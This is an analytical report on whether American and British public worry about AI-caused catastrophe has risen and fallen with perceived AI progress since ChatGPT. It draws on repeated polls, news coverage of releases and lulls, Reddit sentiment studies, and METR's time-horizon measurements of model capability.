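# Does concern about AI risk follow perceived AI progress? Polls, news coverage and Congress since 2022

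## What exactly is the claim, and what would count against it?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from lost jobs and faked videos to the fear that AI systems could one day end human life. The subject reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could try for free, on November 30, 2022. On April 3, 2023, the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Broader unease has grown. In June 2026 the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

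Many people think that progress in AI drives public concern about its risks. On this view, people become alarmed when a new system does something startling, and the alarm fades when the news goes quiet. If that is right, support for regulating AI would fall during a year without an impressive release, even if the technology was advancing quickly out of public view.

The testable claim is that worry about AI catastrophe rises within months of a capability jump and falls during a lull. A capability jump is a release or result that many non-specialists noticed and saw as a leap in what AI can do. ChatGPT's launch is the clearest example. A lull is a period in which news coverage widely described AI progress as slowing, whatever the measurements showed. Both definitions depend on what people saw and read, because an advance that only specialists heard about cannot have frightened anyone else.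 The dates of jumps and lulls need to be fixed before looking at the polls, because someone who finds jumps by searching for rises in worry will confirm the claim every time. "Within months" also cannot stretch to a year or two, because almost any rise in worry would then follow some release.

### Progress, belief about progress, worry and salience

Discussions of this topic often confuse actual AI progress with perceived progress. Actual progress is the change in what AI systems can do, which researchers track with tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. Perceived progress is how fast people believe AI is improving, which can differ from how fast it actually is.

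Pollsters seldom measure perceived progress directly. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, is an exception. It found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% not as fast. The measure is imperfect, since someone who expected rapid progress and saw it would answer "about as fast". For most of the period since 2022 no such figure exists, so perceived progress has to be inferred from news coverage.

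Stated worry about catastrophe is what people report on extinction-concern questions, which are about how worried they are that AI could end humanity or threaten its survival. General-concern questions are about AI's overall effects. In the same poll, Quinnipiac University found 80% very or somewhat concerned about AI on a question that named no particular danger. Some of those people may have been thinking of extinction and others of higher electricity bills, and the figure doesn't show how many had each concern.

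Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about or vote on, not how worried they say they are when asked. The gap between worry and salience is very large for AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction likely left AI off that list. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had found something similar in April 2023, when 72% of the 2,444 American adults it polled worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

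Actual AI progress can lead to political pressure only if people hear about it, believe it, find it threatening, and then care about it more than about prices or health care. The everyday version of the claim leaves out these steps.

### How a repeated poll works

Pollsters measure changes in opinion by asking the same question, word for word, of a new sample recruited in the same way, and comparing the answers. This shows only the net change. A six-point rise in the share who are worried could mean that 6% of people became worried and nobody stopped, or that 16% became worried while 10% stopped.

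Few good series of this kind exist. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, although Germany had a monthly one between 2020 and 2024. Our World in Data describes most AI surveys as snapshots and names two YouGov series, on job automation and robot intelligence, among the few exceptions.

Question wording can spoil a comparison between polls, as two that YouGov ran in April 2023 show. In the large poll of April 3, YouGov asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether respondents supported a six-month pause in some AI development, and then how concerned they were about extinction. The pause question mentioned an open letter from technology leaders that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics objected that this could make people anxious. So YouGov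 ran a second version a few days later with 1,000 adult citizens. It opened with a question about the end of humanity from any cause. Respondents then rated how likely AI and eight other threats, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids, were to cause it. Those who called an AI catastrophe impossible skipped the follow-up about concern. The pause question came after that.

The two versions gave nearly the same result. In the first, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned; in the second, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. On the longer list, AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each.

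Wording may still have made a difference, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Dropping the alarming letter could have lowered concern, while opening with human extinction could have raised it. The question about a pause was worded identically in both polls, yet support fell from 69% to 61%, though the letter was fresher news during the first poll, which may explain some of the drop. In the second poll, only 43% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it, which makes no sense if the answers are estimates of risk. Naming a specific danger seems to raise concern by itself.

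Rethink Priorities also found the phrase "how concerned" ambiguous, because a respondent might take it as asking how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When the group separated these meanings, the numbers were lower. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50, and that 4% would pick AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Answers to general questions about AI also vary between polls. In the same poll, 48% expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 9% a few months earlier in a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves. The answer options also differed, so the description of AI may not account for the whole gap.

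The level of worry in any one poll is therefore a poor guide. Changes in the answers to an identically worded question are much more useful. YouGov's 46% from April 2023 is comparable to a later YouGov result on the same question, but not to The Argument's 27%, which comes from asking registered voters about likelihood.

The second difficulty is who answers. A probability-based panel recruits people by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up, often through an advertisement or for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three of each against 28 official figures on topics such as voting and employment. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. YouGov's panel is opt-in, as are most samples in this field. Among the studies that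 Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability sampling.

This matters less for trends than it seems, because a panel that overstates worry by five points every time still gives the correct change from one reading to the next. A trend can mislead if the panel's members change over the years, and chatbots have created a new way for that to happen. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that was funded by the survey company Prolific and based on its detection tool. In the study, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms contained text that a machine had probably written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth firm.

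Sampling error is the part that arithmetic can handle. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √d

where d, the design effect, is the extra uncertainty that comes from weighting the sample to match the population. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives a typical case. With 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, the margin is 3.5 points; without the weighting it would have been 2.7.

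A change between two polls carries the error of both, so its margin is √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the separate margins. YouGov (2025) found that extinction concern rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The June poll had a margin of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points, which the six-point rise barely exceeds. The share also fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults. Allowing for a normal amount of weighting, that fall is about equal to its margin, so it could be a real change or noise.

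Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns that two polls are almost always too few to measure a change reliably. Several polls that move in the same direction are better evidence than one large jump. In polls of about a thousand people, a change of less than five or six points means little unless other polls show it too.

### Five predictions

If perceived progress drives worry about catastrophe, the record should have these features:

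1. Worry rises after jumps. On a fixed extinction-concern question, more people should be concerned in the readings just after a jump than in those just before. A flat line across a jump that most people noticed counts against the claim.
2. Worry falls in lulls. If concern holds steady or climbs while the newspapers are full of stories about AI hitting a wall, the claim is in trouble.
3. Parties and countries move alike. People start from different places (Dreksler and colleagues note that respondents in China and India are often more positive about AI than those in the United States or Britain), but the same release should push them in the same direction, provided they heard about it.
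4. Extinction questions respond more than general ones. A more capable system makes a takeover easier to imagine, but need not make anyone's working day or news feed worse. There is a catch here, because a general question on which 80% are already concerned has little room left to rise.
5. Rises and falls are symmetrical. A lull should undo roughly what a jump did. The opposite pattern is a ratchet, in which concern rises after an event and does not fall back to where it was.

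The second and fifth predictions depend on whether worry follows how fast AI seems to be improving or how capable it already seems, which people who make the claim rarely specify. Worry that follows speed should fall during a lull, but worry that follows capability should level off, because the chatbots that alarmed people last year still exist. A ratchet would be no surprise if worry follows capability. The usual claim is about speed, since people who make it talk about concern fading.

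### Attention cycles and focusing events

The economist Anthony Downs gave a reason to doubt the claim long before ChatGPT. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. His example was the environment, where concern had grown far faster than conditions had changed. In this issue-attention cycle, a problem at first worries only experts and interest groups. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is briefly confident of a solution. When people see what they would have to give up to solve the problem, they lose interest because they get discouraged, avoid thinking about it or get bored, often as a newer issue arrives. After that, the problem gets public attention only now and then.

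If this applies to AI, attention could fall even without a lull, because people had heard enough. The fall would be incomplete, since Downs thought that problems that had been through the cycle kept more attention on average than those not yet discovered. However, Downs was writing mainly about attention, which is closer to salience than to stated worry. He also meant the cycle for problems with no lasting excitement of their own, and it is doubtful that AI is one, since it keeps producing new spectacles.

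In work on disasters in the late 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland described focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or hint at greater harm to come, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. They can push an issue onto the political agenda. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to product launches and treats ChatGPT's as a case. A launch fits the definition only loosely, because it injures nobody and people have to infer the threat.

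Their study of 3.8 million tweets from the first two months found that the tone grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined the conversation late, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A change in who is speaking can therefore look like a change in opinion. Polls that draw a representative sample each time have some protection against this, but counts of posts or articles have none.

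### Rival explanations

Elite cues are perhaps the most serious rival explanation. An elite cue is a public signal about what to think on an issue, given by someone with unusual influence over AI policy or opinion, mainly a lawmaker, official, company leader or AI researcher. If these cues drive worry, it should rise after prominent warnings even when no new system has appeared, and it should not change after a startling release that no prominent person calls dangerous.

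If concern followed harmful incidents rather than perceived progress, it would rise after accidents, frauds and security breaches, even during a lull in AI progress. An impressive but harmless result in mathematics would raise it very little.

If job fears are behind concern about AI risk, that concern should track layoffs and hiring, be highest in exposed occupations, and show up more on general questions than on questions about extinction. Rauchfleisch and colleagues did find that people in programming and mathematical work joined the discussion of ChatGPT earlier, and were more favourable, than those whose work centres on writing. But while extinction concern rose in the spring of 2025, YouGov found 35% of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, the same share as in July 2023.

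Party loyalty would make Democrats and Republicans diverge once their leaders took sides, and might reverse the gap when the other party won the White House. This is the opposite of the third prediction.

If worry about AI came from general distrust of technology firms, it would grow as the companies' reputations worsened, and so would fears about other technologies. One measure is the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). In a separate poll, YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology" in the extinction question, and 41% were still concerned. Part of the apparent fear of AI may therefore be an older fear of technology in general, although many of those respondents may have been thinking of AI anyway.

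These explanations can all be partly true, and the record is too short to separate them cleanly. It holds a handful of jumps and lulls and perhaps a dozen poll results for any one question about extinction. A well-measured failure of worry to rise after a famous leap, or to fall in a widely reported lull, would refute a simple version of the claim. But the record is too short to prove causation. If worry were equally likely to rise or fall after each event for unrelated reasons, it would still match the claim on all of four events one time in sixteen.

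The events also tend to happen close together. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in mid-March 2023, and the open letter calling for a pause followed about a week later. YouGov ran its first poll on extinction from AI less than two weeks after that, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. High concern in that poll could reflect the model, the letter or an attitude that predated both. The most useful cases are the rarer ones in which only a release or only a warning occurred.

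## When did people think AI was leaping ahead, and when did they think it had stalled?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were clear jumps in perceived progress, and the months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 were a clear lull. The evidence for other jumps and lulls is weaker, for reasons that vary by case. The dates below are based only on releases and news coverage, not on polls about worry.

### Jumps

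The new thing about ChatGPT was its free website, where anyone could type a question. It ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and programmers had been able to use similar models for months. In February 2023 Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. UBS's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Pew Research Center found that by mid-March, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, although only 14% had used it.

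GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023. OpenAI reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. People with no interest in software could understand that comparison. The next day, The New York Times ran a column headlined "GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary".

It is less clear that R1 made people think AI was leaping ahead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model on January 20, 2025. A week later its app led Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, so non-specialists clearly noticed. But R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI already sold, and much of the coverage was about its low cost and Chinese origin. People could have concluded that AI had become cheaper, or that China had caught up, without thinking that AI could do anything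 new. If worry about catastrophe did not rise after R1, that is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that concern follows perceived progress.

The first jump in perceived AI progress in 2026 came in February. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story on a British radio station's website, described a technology world closely following updates to a single graph. The latest update had moved the mood "from feverish to panicked". The graph plots the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from the nonprofit METR. Five days before the story, METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Radio audiences don't usually hear about benchmarks, so the alarm had probably spread some way beyond specialists.

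Then, in October and November, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The New York Times covered one of these results under the headline "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science". These were leaps by any specialist's standard. It is unclear how many other people saw them that way, because the problems are hard to explain and the solutions didn't affect most readers' lives.

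Startling results kept arriving between February and November 2026 without a widely reported slowdown, so it makes more sense to treat the year as one long jump than as several separate ones. AI share prices fell that autumn, but mainly because investors worried about financing and returns.

### Lulls

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model was improving on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports about several companies. The concern was about scaling, which means training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. Talk of AI "hitting a wall" became so common that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall". The story ran mostly in the business and technology press and lasted about eleven weeks, until DeepSeek's R1 model displaced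 it, so people who followed only general news could easily have missed it.

The lull after GPT-5 was more noticeable. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Within a week, The New Yorker published an essay called "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times soon asked whether AI was hitting a wall. This time ordinary users could judge for themselves, because OpenAI moved hundreds of millions of them to the new model at once. Talk of a stall faded in late November, after Google and Anthropic released well-received models within a week of each other.

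| Dates | Event | Classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT | Clear jump | None |
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | Clear jump | Very close to ChatGPT and to public warnings |
| November 2024 to late January 2025 | Reports that scaling had hit a wall | Weak lull | Mostly in the business and technology press |
| January 20–27, 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Doubtful jump | Coverage was largely about cost and China |
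| August 7 to late November 2025 | Disappointment with GPT-5 | Clear lull | Users were also angry about losing the old model |
| From February 2026 | New frontier models | Jump, spread over months | No single date |
| October and November 2026 | Mathematical results | Doubtful jump | Hard for non-specialists to judge |

### What people said about AI's pace and ability

The few polls that come close to measuring perceived progress suggest that the public's view of AI's abilities has changed much less than the headlines have.

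Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares answers from 2023 and 2026 on whether AI does particular tasks better than, worse than or about as well as people. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their view moved only as far as "about as well". Opinion on hiring recommendations hardly changed. The share who thought AI was better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. These are small changes for three years in which chatbots went from a novelty to a common tool. Two readings also can't show whether opinion rose steadily or dipped in 2025.

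Quinnipiac University's March 2026 question about the pace of AI is the most direct measure available. It found that 51% thought AI was moving faster than they had expected and 8% thought it was moving more slowly. The gap between men and women was larger than the gap between the parties: 56% of women and 45% of men said faster, compared with 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. Young and middle-aged adults gave similar answers. The poll also found that 21% said AI affected their daily lives a lot and 17% said not at all. Those figures had barely changed since April 2025, although more people were using AI for research and data analysis. Many Americans evidently think AI is advancing quickly even though its effect on their own lives has hardly changed.

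The 8% is weak evidence that the GPT-5 lull had little effect on public opinion, because Quinnipiac ran the poll about four months after the lull ended, and new models may have changed people's minds by then.

One poll was taken during the lull, when YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo between October 23 and 27, 2025. Android Central reported that 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". That statement combines two claims, and some people who agreed may have cared about only one of them. In the same poll, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, so at least a quarter of respondents must have called both statements likely. Both could be true if AI matched human intelligence but never exceeded it, though it is doubtful that so many people held such a precise view. More likely, people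 have loose impressions of where AI is heading and agree with whatever sounds reasonable.

YouGov also has a longer series, which Our World in Data (2026) republishes. Twice a year since January 2021, it has asked a little over 1,000 American adults which statement they most agree with: that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become more intelligent in the future, or that they never will. Respondents can also choose "none of these" or "don't know". The fixed wording is valuable, but the question is poor at detecting lulls because "in the future" has no deadline. Someone who decided in 2025 that progress had stalled could keep choosing the same answer. The word "robots" may also make people think of walking machines instead of chatbots.

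Comparisons with named people have a different problem. AI is the same in every comparison, so differences in the results reflect opinions of the people. YouGov found that 52% of Americans thought AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51% thought it was better than Joe Biden, but only 37% thought it was better than Barack Obama. The astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of 14 people whom more respondents rated above AI than below it.

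### How Reddit users reacted to new models

Social media can fill some of the gaps between polls, because people post every day. The largest study of how releases changed opinion, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), analyses 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit forums about AI products. A language model identified the AI systems each post mentioned and labelled the poster's attitude to each one as positive, neutral or negative. On 150 posts that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched the majority's reasonably well.

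Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts about a company's models in equal periods before and after each release. The periods ranged from 25 days on each side for DeepSeek to 131 for Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's were 46 days. They based the lengths on the gaps between each company's releases, so that reactions to one model would overlap less with reactions to the next.

| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
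|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | −3.5 | +10.3 |

The figures for GPT-5 are weak evidence of a lull, and those for R1 are weak evidence against a jump. The number of posts is a better guide to a jump than their tone. Posts that mentioned DeepSeek, R1's maker, and no other company's models grew from 119 to 2,253, about 19-fold. Many of the negative ones came from people who couldn't get in because DeepSeek's servers were overloaded, and others complained about censorship. Posts that compared R1 with rival models included a good deal of admiration.

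Part of the anger at GPT-5 was about OpenAI withdrawing its predecessor, GPT-4o, rather than about AI progress. Some users did complain of worse performance, which fits the talk of a stall. Others described GPT-4o as a companion they had lost, or said that the change had broken their writing and coding routines. Those complaints fell sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November.

GPT-4o itself had caused a different disappointment in May 2024, when complaints about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise for any theme in the study. They rose because most users could not yet try the talking, seeing assistant that OpenAI had demonstrated. Such a demonstration can still look like a leap to people watching the news.

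The study therefore measures satisfaction with products, which differs from beliefs about how fast AI is improving and differs even more from fear of AI. The labelling model was told to count news about benchmarks and general commentary as neutral unless the post's author took a position on the system, so a post by someone terrified of how capable GPT-5 would become could have counted as neutral. Reddit users who join forums about AI are also more technical than most people, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

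### Measured progress

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of what AI systems could do over this period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it often finishes them much sooner.

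METR hires professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

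The early figures in the table below are METR's, as reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of course material. The last figure comes from METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

| Model | Release or reading | Horizon at 50% success | Coverage at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Little public interest |
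| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | Clear jump |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 6.6 minutes | Neither jump nor lull |
| Best model measured | March 2025 | About 1 hour | After R1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Start of a lull |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | End of a lull |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Long jump |

Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because METR has since added much longer tasks. It needed them because, as it was warning by May 2026, its existing tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

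The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

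However, the same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

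### Where perception and measurement parted

ChatGPT's launch brought the largest jump in perceived AI progress but very little measured improvement. METR dates GPT-3.5 to eight months before the launch and puts its time horizon at under a minute. If people became worried in December 2022, they were reacting to a technology that already existed but was new to them. GPT-4 was a jump in both perception and measured ability, with a time horizon about nine times that of GPT-3.5.

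Progress really did plateau after GPT-4, but few people described it that way, and public interest in AI was intense. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the horizon of OpenAI's best models hardly changed, apart from a reading of 8.5 minutes in November 2023. Fithian's result makes the plateau more striking, because a small gain in ability in that range should have lengthened the horizon a lot. Reddit posts about OpenAI became steadily more negative between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but probably not because of the plateau, since they were still getting more negative in late 2025, when ability was growing fast.

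In late 2024, by contrast, the press reported that AI had hit a wall while the horizon was rising from 6.6 minutes to about an hour. The reports had some basis, because they were mainly about the returns from larger training runs, and the companies had begun to get gains by training models to reason at length before answering. The graph also overstates progress in that period, because much of the increase fell in the range where Fithian found that progress was easy.

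The clearest split came in the autumn of 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5's horizon as 27 minutes longer than that of Grok 4, the previous record holder, which was an improvement but not a leap. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with horizons doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but there was no very large jump. So even some specialists who measured progress closely were disappointed, because their expectations had risen faster than the models improved. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled GPT-5's horizon.

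Some evidence supported users who saw no improvement that autumn. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the length of task the model could handle fell to 27 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. GPT-5 scored 25 minutes by the same standard. People who give a model only short tasks may not notice that it can attempt harder ones if it still fails about as often on the short ones.

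This gap between tests and everyday experience persisted in 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from inside AI companies and found that the projected time horizons at 80% success were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. METR's staff asked models to design new AI tests and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fast progress on tasks that a computer can mark is consistent with the small changes Gallup found in how people rate AI at driving or giving advice.

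Among people who follow AI closely, METR's graph has itself become a reason to think AI is advancing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the graph on social media, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought it introduced many people to the idea that AI would matter a great deal. METR's figures may therefore track the progress perceived by lawmakers' advisers or AI researchers much better than the progress perceived by voters.

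In 2026 coverage and ability rose together, so either could explain a rise in worry that year. The lull after GPT-5 is much more informative. Worry should have fallen between August and November 2025 if it follows the perceived pace of progress, and held steady or risen if it follows what AI can do. But steady or rising worry would count against the first explanation only if the public had noticed the lull, and there is little sign in the polls that it did. The plateau of 2023 and early 2024 is also useful, because large gains in measured ability cannot explain any rise in worry then.

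The timing of the polls also matters, because the lulls were short. The late-2024 lull lasted about eleven weeks and the one after GPT-5 about fifteen. YouGov asks its question on robots twice a year. One wave, dated January 2, 2025, fell during the first lull, but the next two, in late June and on December 31, fell before and after the second.

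## Did worry about AI catastrophe rise after ChatGPT and GPT-4?

Worry rose in 2023, though not in the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch. At least five organisations each asked the public a question before 2023 and repeated it by August of that year, and all five found more concern or less trust the second time. Four reported the change in percentage points, which ranged from 5 to 14.

None of these before-and-after comparisons uses a question about how worried people are that AI will end humanity. YouGov and another of the five did ask Americans about that in April 2023, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out, and neither organisation had an earlier result to compare. The strict version of the claim therefore can't be tested for the two clearest jumps on record. The closest substitutes are questions about what might cause human extinction and broader questions about concern and safety.

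### General concern

Pew Research Center has the largest sample of the five, and it recruits its panel at random. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. Later readings have stayed within two points of 52%.

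The 2023 figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), which reports a survey of 11,201 adults conducted between July 31 and August 6. The margin of error is under two points, too small to explain the 14-point rise. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld (2023) that it was "a notable shift in public opinion". Most of the net change came from the group with equally mixed feelings, which fell from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

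Pew's figures don't support the idea that concern rose because more people had heard about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose only from 26% to 33%. In December, 31% of that group were concerned, compared with 39% of people who had heard a little, so growing awareness alone should have lowered concern slightly, if it had any effect. But concern jumped in both groups, to 47% among those who had heard a lot and 58% among those who had heard a little. Newcomers to the group that had heard a lot can't account for its rise either. Even if all of them had been concerned, which is very unlikely, and nobody else had changed their mind, only about 46% of the group would have been concerned. What people heard about AI, or saw it do, seems to have changed more than the number who had heard of it.

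MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, had the Harris Poll ask American adults before and after ChatGPT's release whether they agreed with the statement "I believe today's AI technologies are safe and secure". On November 3–7, 2022, just over three weeks before the release, 48% of 2,050 adults agreed (MITRE, 2023). On July 13–17, 2023, 39% of 2,063 adults agreed, according to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023). The share who thought AI was ready for critical defence missions fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who wanted industry to invest more in making sure AI works as intended rose from 70% to 81%.

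Before ChatGPT, concern about AI had been falling in MITRE's polling. The Harris Poll asked 2,037 adults in October 2021 how concerned they were about five possible problems with AI, and by November 2022 concern about all five had fallen. Concern about AI controlling infrastructure such as water and electricity fell the most, from 77% to 63%, and concern about malicious use fell the least, from 82% to 78%. These questions differ from the one about safety, so the results can't be joined into a single trend. But together with the lack of change in Pew's results from 2021 to 2022, they make it unlikely that the rise in 2023 merely continued an earlier one.

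Neither organisation's question is about catastrophe. MITRE's Douglas Robbins attributed the public's doubts to worries about jobs and faked photos and videos. Pew's 52% would include both people with those worries and people afraid of human extinction.

### AI as a cause of human extinction

In Britain, a YouGov question comes closer. It asks people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list of ten, including nuclear war, pandemics, solar flares and "Robots / artificial intelligence". In 2016, 5% chose AI, and in January 2022, 7% of 1,747 adults did (YouGov 2022). By the middle of 2023 it was 17%, and AI was the only cause on the list to have gained since early 2022.

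YouGov (2023) described the ten-point rise as a sudden increase after six years of tracking, but the published series has only four readings, two of them weeks apart in early 2022. In Clive Field's catalogue of British polls, *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* (2016) lists 1,581 adults surveyed on September 11–12, 2016, for the first reading, and *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (2023) lists 2,076 surveyed on May 31 and June 1, 2023, for the last. The rise is several times the margin of error, but with no readings between February 2022 and the end of May 2023, it could have happened at any point in those 15 months.

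The question also measures how people rank possible causes of extinction, not how much they fear them. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) all stayed well ahead of AI. Although more Britons named AI as a possible cause, they were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes, and only about one in ten did.

Answers changed more on YouGov's companion question, which asked whether the government should prepare realistic contingency plans for each threat. Support for planning against robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, or about three points a year. It then reached 64% within 15 months. Some of the public's caution about AI therefore predates ChatGPT, but it grew much faster afterwards.

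The numbers are lower when the question doesn't mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked Americans to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counted anyone who mentioned AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. By its own figures, that share rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023.

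The rise from 6.9% to 12.3% is growth of 78%, not the 178% the Observatory reported. The samples were also small. About 43 of the 350 people in the April round mentioned AI. If the December round was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is four to five points, only just below the 5.4-point rise. The Observatory recruited paid participants through Prolific, and in its later write-up, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it called the method rough and admitted that some participants did not take the questions seriously. This would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with YouGov's.

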